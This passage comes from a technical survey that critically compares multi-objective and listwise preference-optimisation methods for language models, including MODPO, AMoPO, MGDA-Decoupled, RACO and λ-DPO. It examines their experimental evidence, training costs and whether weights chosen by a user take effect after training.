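Gupta and colleagues found that MPO improved steadily as the number of responses rose to eight. Haldar and colleagues found that ranking more candidates helped both Plackett-Luce and f-RPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Tang and Feng's results were mixed. Longer lists probably help most when the labels can distinguish the additional responses, which Haldar and colleagues ensured by discarding lists with close scores.

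### Other explanations for the gains

Zhao and colleagues' single-pair method used as many labels as their other methods, because they had to score all nine responses to find the best and worst. A developer who could afford only two labels per prompt would get two arbitrary responses, often closer in quality than the best and worst of nine. The experiment therefore measures the value of training on more of the labelled responses, but not the value of paying for more labels.

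Scoring a model with the reward model that labelled its training data is another problem. Liu and colleagues used one reward model to label the lists, choose the best checkpoint and produce one of the final scores. On the Anthropic dialogues, that reward model preferred all-pairs DPO's responses to the reference responses 91% of the time, while PaLM 2 preferred them only 45% of the time. The order of the four losses in the first table was the same under both judges for the dialogues, but a reward model's own score is clearly a poor measure of the size of an improvement. Zhao and colleagues likewise used ArmoRM for both the labels and one of their four measures, and Haldar and colleagues' ranking tests measure agreement with the reward model that ordered the training lists.

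Judges also tend to favour longer responses. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval, the average response length was 877 for single-pair DPO, 1,054 for all-pairs DPO and 1,120 for the NDCG loss. They do not state which model these lengths come from. Among the methods with a reported length, the four with the longest responses also have the four highest AlpacaEval win rates on Mistral-7B. This does not prove bias, since longer responses may contain more useful detail, but a bias towards length could explain part of the gain. Gupta and colleagues' length-adjusted win rates reduce this problem.

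Most of these experiments were also offline, with the lists fixed before training. As the policy changes, it may stop producing responses like those in the lists, making their ranking less relevant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with fresh responses, increasing the number of responses from two to four gave no benefit without the robust term, so offline results may overstate the benefit of longer lists in online training.

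### The cost of K responses

How much work it takes to label a longer list depends on the labeller. Liu and colleagues' reward model compares responses two at a time, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list length. Eight responses require 28 comparisons, while two require one. A reward model such as ArmoRM, which scores each response separately, needs eight scores instead of two. With either model, generating eight responses takes about four times as much compute as generating two.

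Training costs rise more slowly than the number of responses. Zhao and colleagues report the following times for one pass through the training prompts.

| Model and loss | 2 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 3 h 28 min | 12 h 38 min |
| Mistral-7B, NDCG loss | not reported | 11 h 39 min |
| Qwen2-0.5B, DPO | 3 h 17 min | 7 h 14 min |
| Qwen2-0.5B, NDCG loss | 3 h 24 min | 7 h 23 min |

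The soft sorting in the NDCG loss takes about 50 times as long as DPO's comparisons, but both are a small part of total training time. Most of the time goes into computing the probability of each response, which every loss requires. A developer who already trains on all pairs can therefore switch to a listwise loss with almost no increase in training time, though the benefit may be small.

Training Mistral-7B on eight responses per prompt takes about 3.6 times as long as training it on one pair, and that time could instead go towards more prompts with one pair each. Gupta and colleagues tested this kind of trade-off. On Mistral-7B, MPO with four responses per prompt and 25% of the training data beat DPO with two responses per prompt and 50% of the data on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. Both used the same total number of responses. MPO also beat DPO when both trained for the same amount of time.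 These comparisons favour using several responses per prompt, but they also change the loss and don't count the resources needed to generate and score the responses.

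## Experiments: one trained model for each weighting

Many studies fix the weights before training and train a separate model for each trade-off. If the resulting models lie along a Pareto front in the order of their weights, the weights have affected training, but such experiments do not test whether a user could change the weights after training.

### MODPO against reinforcement learning

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks with 7-billion-parameter models. In the safety task, the prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers, and the two goals are helpfulness and harmlessness. The training data were 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human preferences for each goal. The researchers trained models with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

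In the second task, the model used a Wikipedia passage to write a long answer to a question. One goal was overall human preference, and the other was relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. The weight on overall preference was 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.

In the cleanest test, Zhou and colleagues relabelled the safety data with two existing reward models and scored the trained models with the same two, so they knew the true rewards. At both $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF, which trains on the weighted sum of rewards with reinforcement learning. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, which a model can achieve by refusing to answer. MODPO's lead was larger at $\beta = 0.5$, but its models drifted slightly further from the reference policy.

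MODPO also beat DPO loss weighting, the plain weighted sum of DPO losses. This fits the theory, since loss weighting counts votes while MODPO uses the size of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues suggest another reason, that MODPO learns one goal at a time while loss weighting learns from two noisy sets of labels at once. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. It also used only the artificial labels. With human labels, the researchers compared MODPO only with RLHF, and MODPO again had the better front, with GPT-4 judging harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judging helpfulness.

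MODPO was ahead for all three pairs of goals in the question-answering task, but the scores came from the same reward models that had guided the training. Some models with a low weight on overall preference learned to copy passages from the source, which avoids factual errors and omissions but doesn't make the answer better.

MODPO's clearest advantage was cost. The table shows the GPU hours needed to train one model.

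| Method | Safety | Long-form question answering |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 13.8 | 34.0 |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as a threefold saving, but the ratio is closer to 3.5. At these rates, training the six safety models takes 24 hours with MODPO and 83 with RLHF.

Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results that lay on a front. The plots therefore show the best trade-offs that training reached, but not how often a given weighting produced worse ones.

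### Training without a reward model

MODPO needs a reward model for every goal but one. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, remove both the reward models and the reference policy. In place of the implicit reward, they use a response's average log-probability per token,

$$\ell_k(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_k)}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $x_k$ is the prompt with added text that names goal $k$ and gives a score for it. The per-token average comes from SimPO, a method for a single goal. The loss for one pair is

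$$-\sum_k w_k \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_k(y_w) - \ell_k(y_l)]\big).$$

In the published algorithm, the same response in each pair is preferred under every goal, and only the added text changes. The loss therefore never includes conflicting preferences about which response is better.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They added scores for instruction following. The table shows win rates against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2.

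| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.5 | 56.4 |
| MODPO | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 56.1 | 58.6 |
| AMoPO, fixed equal weights | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| AMoPO, adaptive weights | 58.5 | 63.9 |

AMoPO beats the best competing method by 2.4 points at 7 billion parameters, where that method is SimPO, and by 4.9 points at 14 billion, where it is CPO, which scored 59.0. These leads are much smaller than the paper's headline figure of a 28.5% improvement over the baselines. DPO is a misleading baseline for the smaller model because AMoPO beats it by 17 points, but SimPO, which has no separate goals, already beats it by 14.6.

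The adaptive weights add little on these two models. For each goal, AMoPO draws a random number from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the model's token probabilities, then uses a softmax to turn the numbers into weights. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the weights usually stay fairly close to equal. For example, if the draws are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the weights are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24.

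AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate near 60% is about 1.7 points, which is larger than the gain from adaptive weights on either model. On Arena-Hard, the adaptive weights lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.8 points. They helped a 32-billion-parameter model more, raising its AlpacaEval score from 65.3 to 69.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 88.4 to 92.0. These benchmarks all measure general quality, so they do not test whether changing the weights changes the balance between objectives.

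### Minimum levels instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to state a minimum standard than a weight. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a method called MOPO, which maximises one primary goal and sets constraints on the others:

$$\max_\pi \; P_1(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_k(\pi) \ge b_k \;\text{ for every other goal } k.$$

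$P_k(\pi)$ is the probability that the policy's response beats a fixed comparison policy's response on goal $k$. The developer chooses the minimum $b_k$, and $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$.

Setting a minimum for one objective can select a compromise that no weight singles out. In the background section, cover letter B scored 7 for helpfulness and 6 for honesty, and cover letter C scored 3 and 9. Suppose a developer wants the highest average helpfulness with an average honesty of at least 7, and ignores the KL penalty. The best policy writes B two thirds of the time and C one third, for an average helpfulness of 5.7. With weights, C scores higher when the weight on helpfulness is just below 0.43, and B scores higher when it is just above. At the weight where they tie, every mixture of the two scores the same.

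*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a dissertation that includes MOPO, tests the method on assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries. The experiments use phi-1.5, a small language model. They compare MOPO's Pareto fronts with those of other methods and vary the minimum for harmlessness. Each new minimum defines a new training problem, just as each new weight does.

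Researchers disagree about how easy MOPO is to tune. Agnihotri describes it as robust to its hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) leave MOPO out of their comparison in *MGDA-Decoupled* because they consider it sensitive to those settings.

### One step with conflicting gradients

Several recent methods keep a separate DPO loss for each goal and change how training combines their gradients. A model with two parameters illustrates the problem they address. Suppose the first goal's loss has gradient $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and the second's has gradient $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Training moves the parameters against the combined gradient $d$, so for a small step, loss $i$ changes by $-g_i \cdot d$ times the step size.

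With equal weights, $d$ is the average, $(1.5, 0.5)$. The first loss falls by 6 per unit of step size, but the second rises by 1, because the larger gradient dominates the average.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. For two gradients that point in conflicting directions, the coefficient on the first is

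$$c_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{2 + 4}{26} = 0.23,$$

and the second gets the remaining 0.77. The combined gradient is $(0.15, 0.77)$, and both losses fall by 0.62. MGDA gives the smaller gradient more weight, which can go wrong when a gradient is small because its goal is nearly finished.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues' method, MGDA-Decoupled, therefore divides each gradient by its loss before calculating the coefficients, then applies the coefficients to the original gradients. This gives more influence to goals with a high remaining loss.

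RACO, Chen and colleagues' method from the theory section, lets the user set weights. The length of its correction to the weighted gradient is a fraction $c$ of that gradient's length. The table shows the results of applying all these methods to the same two gradients, with equal weights for RACO.

| Method | Combined gradient | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.50, 0.50) | −6.0 | +1.0 |
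| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, with losses of 0.8 and 0.4 | (1.00, 0.60) | −4.0 | +0.4 |
| RACO, $c = 0.4$ | (1.05, 0.95) | −4.2 | +0.1 |
| RACO, $c = 0.8$ | (0.61, 1.39) | −2.4 | −0.8 |

MGDA-Decoupled reduces the harm to the second goal but does not remove it. The combination of the rescaled gradients is certain to lower both losses, but the method loses that guarantee when it returns to the original gradients. Whether RACO improves the second goal depends on $c$.

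### RACO's results

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B models on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. The goals were quality, as judged by people, and conciseness, for which the shorter summary was always preferred. The preferred summary differed between the two goals in 60% of the pairs. They compared RACO with AMoPO and weighted DPO at five quality weights from 0.2 to 0.8. With unequal weights, the two baselines generally improved the more heavily weighted goal while worsening the other, whereas RACO improved both and had the best Pareto front.

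This test measured how strongly the model favoured each goal's preferred summary on 2,000 unseen pairs. When the goals disagree on a pair, the two scores always add up to one. A model can therefore improve both averages only by doing better on pairs where the goals agree, so the result doesn't mean that RACO resolved the disagreements. A second test was more direct because it scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness, and RACO led there too.

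On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against each baseline's, using four Qwen and Gemma models. With equal weights, RACO won between 47% and 71% of the comparisons. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, it won between 53% and 77%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/166, so each probably comes from 166 comparisons, and the margin of error would be nearly 8 points. With that margin, half of the 16 results are indistinguishable from a tie. RACO did worst when harmlessness had most of the weight, with a win rate as low as 43%. The judge put harmlessness first, and at those weights RACO traded some harmlessness for helpfulness.

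Weighted DPO is a useful baseline for RACO because RACO reduces to it when $c$ is zero. Chen and colleagues chose $c$ separately for different groups of models: 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, 0.7 for the Gemma one and 0.8 for the base models. Weighted DPO has no $c$ to tune, so an equal search would give it the same number of trials with other learning rates or values of $\beta$.

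The convergence theorem is another reason for this check. RACO converges only to points where plain weighted DPO could also stop, so any advantage must come from the path it takes during training, from stopping early, or from reaching a different such point. The path can matter even when the solution is the same. In a toy problem from Vári-Kakas and colleagues, their method took 265 steps to reach the solution and equal weighting took 1,201.

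### What is left under the same settings

Vári-Kakas and colleagues came closest to comparing the algorithms under equal conditions. They ran every algorithm for one epoch on UltraFeedback with the same learning rate and $\beta = 0.5$, using separate preference pairs for each of four goals. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best answer in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

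| Goal | Gemma-2-2B: before training | Equal weights | MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen2.5-0.5B: before training | Equal weights | MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 | −57.4 | −53.4 | −52.0 |
| Honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | −45.2 | −44.5 | −43.7 |
| Helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 | −61.4 | −57.4 | −57.1 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.2 | −54.9 | −51.7 | −51.4 |

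MGDA-Decoupled scores higher than equal weighting in every row, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. On the Qwen model, helpfulness rose by 4.3 points with MGDA-Decoupled and by 4.0 with equal weighting. On Gemma, only MGDA-Decoupled produced a statistically significant overall improvement, which was 2.3 points. That test compared each method with the starting model, so it does not show that MGDA-Decoupled is better than equal weighting.

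Using the same settings for every method may also favour some over others, since the best learning rate or $\beta$ may differ between them. In Zhao and colleagues' ranking experiments, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the average win rate of all-pairs DPO by more than five points. Tuning each method separately could easily erase or widen a one-point difference.

The data may also have contained few conflicts for MGDA-Decoupled to resolve. Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that the four goals often agree, that their pairs come from the same pool of responses, and that a large $\beta$ pulls all the gradients towards the reference policy. They expect larger gains on goals that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO's results on such goals are consistent with this, but RACO had an extra setting to tune in that comparison. The evidence so far supports a small advantage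 over plain weighted DPO, which may be larger when goals conflict strongly.

### Letting the system choose the weights

MGDA-Decoupled doesn't use a user's weights, because it calculates its own coefficients at every step. Other methods choose weights for each prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, argue that users often don't know what balance suits a question. They train a small network, the adapter, to predict the weights from the prompt.

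The adapter learns from existing preference data. For each preferred response $y^+$, a reward model for every goal gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into target weights:

$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{r_k(x,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j(x,y^+)/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature. This assumes that people preferred the response because it struck a good balance, so its scores should reflect what mattered to them. If the response scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, and $\tau = 1$, the target weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The predicted weights can then replace fixed ones in multi-objective RLHF, or go into the prompt of a model that takes weights as input.

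Adding a constant to a reward learned from comparisons changes none of its predictions, but it changes these target weights. If the honesty model's scores were all 3 points higher, the same response would produce weights of 0.12 and 0.88. Even on a common scale, a high score does not show that a goal mattered. Almost any answer to a question about cooking is harmless, so a high harmlessness score does little to explain why people preferred one recipe to another.

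Liu, Xu and colleagues prove an advantage over fixed weights in their theoretical setting and report improvements in summarisation, question answering and mathematical reasoning.

Dynamic reward weighting, described in the theory section, adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them beforehand. Its results on maths problems were mixed, which suggests that adaptive weighting does not reliably improve on fixed weights.

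### Changing the prompts

The methods above all take the training prompts as given. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (May 2026), Huang, Lin and colleagues argue that the prompts limit the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt, paired the best safe answer with the worst unsafe one where possible, and trained a Llama 3 model on the pairs with DPO.

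Sampling more answers did not improve helpfulness when the researchers trained a model on safety and helpfulness data together. The model was harmless more than 99% of the time, but its helpfulness win rate stayed between 53% and 54.4%, compared with 68.3% after training on helpfulness alone. However many answers the researchers sampled for the safety prompts, over 30% had the lowest possible helpfulness score. When a user asks only for something dangerous, a refusal may be the best safe answer.

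MORA uses a language model to merge such prompts with ordinary requests. It keeps the rewritten prompts that draw both safe and unsafe answers from the model, then forms pairs in which the preferred answer is safe and helpful. The training loss is ordinary DPO. The following results come from a comparison that combined safety data with UltraFeedback.

| Method | Harmless responses (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
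|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO on the mixed data | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| MODPO | 69.4 | 75.0 |
| MO-ODPO, an online DPO method | 95.0 | 69.1 |
| MORA | 96.5 | 79.1 |

MORA leads on both measures, but it trained on 5,856 rewritten prompts in place of the pure safety data, and the baselines did not. Its lead is therefore stronger evidence for the rewritten data than against the other methods' losses. Training MODPO or weighted DPO on the rewritten prompts would show whether a special loss still improves the results.

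The two scores also come from different prompts. AdvBench measures harmlessness on harmful requests, while AlpacaEval measures helpfulness on general ones. A model can do well on both by refusing the harmful requests and answering the general ones, without having to balance the two goals in a single answer. MORA seems to teach a model to tell the two kinds of request apart better, which is valuable, but it doesn't change the trade-off on a request that has no answer that is both safe and helpful.

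### Adding fifteen goals in stages

Most of these experiments have two to four goals. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 15, including accuracy, creativity, candour and ethical compliance. It uses PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, instead of DPO. Training begins with one goal and adds the others one at a time, keeping the earlier ones active.

STAGE uses a short trial run to estimate which goals are hardest, and introduces those first. It adds the next goal once the average reward on every active goal is close to its best level in the current stage, or after 100 steps if that doesn't happen. Within each stage, goals with lower scores get more weight. The weights are proportional to $e^{1-r}$, where $r$ is the goal's score from 0 to 1, so no active goal can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

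Tong and colleagues tested the finished models on 16 benchmark scores with GPT-5-chat as the evaluator. STAGE leads on the averages, but its lead depends heavily on two scores from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too many requests. The last two columns show the averages without those two scores.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B, all 16 | Llama-3-8B, all 16 | Qwen3-0.6B, other 14 | Llama-3-8B, other 14 |
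|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on all goals at once | 39.3 | 57.6 | 40.7 | 59.4 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 62.9 | 40.3 | 60.6 |

Without OR-Bench, STAGE is slightly behind on the smaller model and about one point ahead on the larger one. The rules for adding goals don't account for most of the OR-Bench gains. On the smaller model, a version with adaptive weights but without those rules or the difficulty order scored 88.2 and 51.5 on the two tests, compared with 89.0 and 63.9 for the full method.

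Some other baselines were too weak to be useful comparisons. Two versions of a method that trains on one goal after another averaged below 7 on the Qwen model, which had scored 32.8 before this training. Tong and colleagues adapted these methods to a shared budget and present the comparison as a test of scheduling ideas, not a full reproduction. They ran each configuration only once, so the one-point differences on the other 14 scores could come from chance.

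## A case examined: λ-DPO and its adjustable weights

The methods in the previous section settle the balance between goals before or during training. λ-DPO is meant to let the user choose it instead. It first appeared in June 2025, in *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Dynamic Preference Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which the authors later revised and retitled *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*. The loss combines lists of scored responses with a weight vector, λ. Sun and colleagues state that users can change the balance at inference by picking a different λ, without retraining the model. The published formulas are enough to check that claim.

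### From scores to a loss

Training needs several responses to each prompt and a score for every response on every goal. UltraFeedback, the dataset that Sun and colleagues use, has four responses per prompt and four goals. The method first turns the scores for each goal $k$ into a target distribution $p^{(k)}$ over the responses. A softmax does this, so each response's share is proportional to the exponential of its score. The next step mixes these distributions in proportion to the weights:

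$$p^{\lambda}(y_i \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k \, p^{(k)}(y_i \mid x).$$

The loss is softmax cross-entropy on the implicit rewards $s_i$, with this mixture as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p^{\lambda}(y_i \mid x) \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad P_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The table works through an invented example with two goals and equal weights.

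| Response | Honesty score | Helpfulness score | Honesty target | Helpfulness target | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At the start of training, the policy's softmax gives each response a probability of 0.25. Training then raises the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2, whose targets are above 0.25, and lowers those of the other two.

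Softmax cross-entropy did badly in Liu and colleagues' comparison, although they didn't build their targets the way λ-DPO does. λ-DPO also mixes distributions instead of rewards, so it can disfavour a compromise response that is not the best on any single objective.

The weights do not directly set the shares of the model's answers either. The loss is lowest when $P_\theta$ equals the mixture. Because the implicit reward contains a factor of $\beta$, the policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot (p^{\lambda})^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the mixture to the tenth power. If the reference policy gives the four responses equal probability, response 2's target of 0.42 becomes a 94% share among the four, and response 1's target of 0.32 becomes 6%.

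### Why the weights average out

In these formulas λ affects only the target, and the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ never receives it. Sun and colleagues propose to prepare the policy for every possible trade-off by drawing a new λ at random for each prompt during training. Write $\mathcal{L}_k$ for the loss with goal $k$'s target alone, and $\bar\lambda$ for the average of the weight vectors drawn. Then

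$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}(\theta) &= \sum_k \lambda_k \, \mathcal{L}_k(\theta), \\
\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}(\theta)\big] &= \sum_k \mathbb{E}[\lambda_k] \, \mathcal{L}_k(\theta) \\
&= \mathcal{L}_{\bar\lambda}(\theta).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because cross-entropy is linear in its target. The second holds because $\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$ does not depend on λ, so it can be taken outside the average, provided that the draw of λ is independent of the prompt. The third line follows from the first, with $\bar\lambda$ in place of λ. Training on random weights therefore has the same objective as training on their average. When λ is uniform over all weight vectors, as in the paper, every goal has an average weight of $1/m$, so the objective is the one with equal weights.

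Sun and colleagues nearly derive this result. In their appendix, they write the training objective as an average over λ of $\sum_k \lambda_k \mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$, then change the order of summation to get a more compact formula. Replacing each $\lambda_k$ with its average at that point would have removed λ from the objective.

In the example, suppose half the training steps put a weight of 0.8 on honesty and the other half put 0.8 on helpfulness. The target for response 1 is 0.47 on the first kind of step and 0.18 on the second. The policy receives the same prompt on both kinds of step and can assign response 1 only one probability, so training pushes that probability toward the average target, 0.32, which is the equal mixture. After training, a user who wants 80% honesty and a user who wants 80% helpfulness get the same distribution over answers.

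Random weights add noise to each step, which can change where a training run of limited length ends up. Sun and colleagues suggest that such variation may act as a regulariser, helping to prevent overfitting. That is plausible, but noise in the target does not train the model to link a weight to a behaviour.

The argument would fail if the policy took λ as an input. Each $\mathcal{L}_k$ would then depend on λ and could not be factored out of the average, and the model could learn a different response distribution for each weighting. Sun and colleagues cite universal value function approximators, a reinforcement learning technique from 2015, as an inspiration for sampling λ. Those networks receive the goal as an input alongside the state, but λ-DPO does not give the policy λ.

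### Looking for another route

λ might still reach a finished model by some route that the formulas leave out. It could be in the prompt, change the parameters, or alter how the system picks words from the model's probabilities. Sun and colleagues rule out all three. They describe their method as giving control without modifying prompts or decoding strategies, and they say that changing λ at inference leaves the parameters alone.

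The code in the paper's appendix matches the formulas. For each batch it loads the tokens of the prompts and responses, a mask that marks padding, labels that identify the response tokens, and the target distributions. It passes only the tokens and the mask to the model, so the model gets no information about which goal matters more. Each response appears in the batch four times, once for each goal, but the code computes its log-probability from one copy and reuses the result for all four goals.

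The code also departs from the formulas by dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, whereas the formula for the implicit reward uses the total. This prevents long responses from having larger rewards merely because they are long, but it makes the targets much harder to reach. With $\beta = 0.1$, meeting the target under the total-based formula requires response 2 to gain a factor of about 15 in probability over response 1, relative to the reference policy. With the per-token average, it must gain about that factor per token. Training would fall well short of such a target unless $\beta$ were much larger, so the derivation is a loose guide to what the trained models learned.

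### Random weights and the learned scheduler

The first version of the paper contained no results but announced a comparison of three ways to choose λ: drawing it uniformly, normalising draws from a Gaussian distribution, and putting all the weight on a single goal. The uniform and Gaussian schemes both treat the goals alike, so both give each of four goals an average weight of one quarter. By the argument above, they would have trained on the same objective with different amounts of noise. The later versions do not report this comparison.

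Sun and colleagues added a scheduler that learns which weightings to sample. They trained five models, one for each goal alone and one with equal weights, and recorded each model's average accuracy on six benchmarks. They then fitted a quadratic polynomial that predicts accuracy from the four weights. They drew ten random weight vectors λ, predicted the accuracy for each, and turned the predictions into sampling probabilities, so that a new training run would more often use the vectors with higher predicted accuracy.

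Five measurements cannot determine the quadratic's 15 coefficients, because infinitely many quadratics pass through all five points exactly. The published quadratic does not fit all five, even allowing for the rounding of its coefficients. It predicts an accuracy of 0.452 for equal weights, but the measured accuracy was 0.461, the best of the five. The scheduler's predictions for the ten sampled vectors range from 0.449 to 0.459, all below the accuracy already measured for equal weights.

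A better fit would not have made the weights adjustable, because the scheduler also draws λ without giving it to the policy as input. The ten vectors average about (0.20, 0.24, 0.32, 0.25), or (0.21, 0.28, 0.30, 0.21) when weighted by their sampling probabilities. A developer could get the same objective by training with the second set of weights from the start. Those weights are also close to equal, so it is unsurprising that the scheduler's model scored 0.462 and the equal-weight model 0.461.

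### What the benchmarks measured

The following table gives the average accuracy of the models in the weighting experiments, in per cent. Each row is a separate training run.

| Weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 45.93 |
| Honesty only | 45.98 |
| Instruction following only | 45.43 |
| Fluency only | 45.48 |
| Equal weights | 46.12 |
| Learned scheduler | 46.2 |

In a later version, the four single-goal averages are even closer together, between 45.53 and 45.78. Sun and colleagues argue that the equal-weight model's higher score supports keeping an explicit λ, which they say gives fine-grained control over trade-offs. But moving all the weight from one goal to another changed the average by at most about half a point, and each change required training a new model.

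Differences this small could easily come from the choice of test questions. The six benchmarks count equally in the average, but they range from about 15,000 questions in MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, to 273 in WSC273, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3 points on WSC273 and about 0.7 points on the average. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model answers the same questions. If exactly one of two models is right on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.4 points.

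The equal-weight model leads the honesty model by 0.14 points, a gap that two or three more correct answers on WSC273 would produce. The scheduler's lead over equal weights is equivalent to one or two more correct answers.

In the later version, the equal-weight model scores either above or below all four single-goal models on each of the six benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance. If only luck separated the five runs, the equal-weight run would have a 40% chance of being the highest or lowest on any one benchmark, and a less than 1% chance of being so on all six if the benchmarks were independent. They are not entirely independent, since one unusual run can affect several scores at once. Averaging four sets of scores may produce a cleaner training signal than using one set, or the equal-weight run may have had a different set-up from the others. Repeating every run with several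 random seeds would help to tell these explanations apart.

The benchmarks are also weak measures of the four goals. Besides MMLU and WSC273, they cover school science, common-sense sentence completion, arithmetic word problems and, in TruthfulQA, questions that tend to draw false answers. A model could become more helpful or more fluent without its scores changing. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring one of the goals, honesty, yet the model trained only on helpfulness did best on it, ahead of the one trained only on honesty.

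Sun and colleagues name their goals inconsistently. They call the third goal instruction following in their discussion and coherence in an appendix. In a later version of the paper, they call the fourth truthfulness in one place and fluency in another. UltraFeedback contains ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so the "fluency" model probably learned from truthfulness scores. If so, neither the model trained on honesty nor the one trained on truthfulness came first on the benchmark for truthful answers.

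Testing the claim about inference would require one trained model, several settings of λ and separate ratings of its answers for each goal. Sun and colleagues never change λ on a finished model, and they do not score answers for helpfulness, honesty or fluency. In the first version of the paper, they planned to have a reward model compare different models' answers, which would at least have measured quality directly, but the later versions do not report those win rates.

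### The gain over DPO

The comparison with DPO gives firmer support for λ-DPO as a training method with fixed weights. Sun and colleagues report that average accuracy rose by 2.8% on a small Qwen chat model and by 1.7% on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. On an average of about 45%, a relative increase of 1.7% would be less than 0.8 points, close to the standard error. A later version of the paper covers four models and adds SimPO as a second baseline.

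If the gains are real, they could have several causes. DPO learns from a winner and a loser, while λ-DPO learns from four responses, uses the size of the gaps between their scores and combines four goals. The single-goal models also use four responses and graded targets, so comparing them with the equal-weight model helps to isolate the effect of combining goals. They average 45.7%, 0.4 points below the equal-weight model. If they used the same Llama model as the comparison with DPO, and if the 1.7% gain is in points, about three quarters of that gain came from something other than combining goals.

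The extra responses are the most likely source of λ-DPO's improvement, as they also accounted for most of the improvement in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B. Training DPO on all six pairs from each list would test this. For now, developers have some reason to try λ-DPO's loss with equal weights on a small model, but no reason to expect λ to have any effect after training.

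## Experiments: one model that takes the weights as input

The weights in λ-DPO have no effect after training because the policy never receives them. A weight-conditioned policy does receive them, which makes control possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can learn to ignore an input. Lee and colleagues work out what training would then produce. If the training weights favour none of the $M$ goals on average, the best policy that ignores them is

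$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{M\beta}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m(x,y)\Big).$$

This is the optimal policy for equal weights, so every user gets the same compromise, as with λ-DPO. Experiments therefore have to show both that the model writes good answers and that it responds to the weights.

### How the weights reach the model

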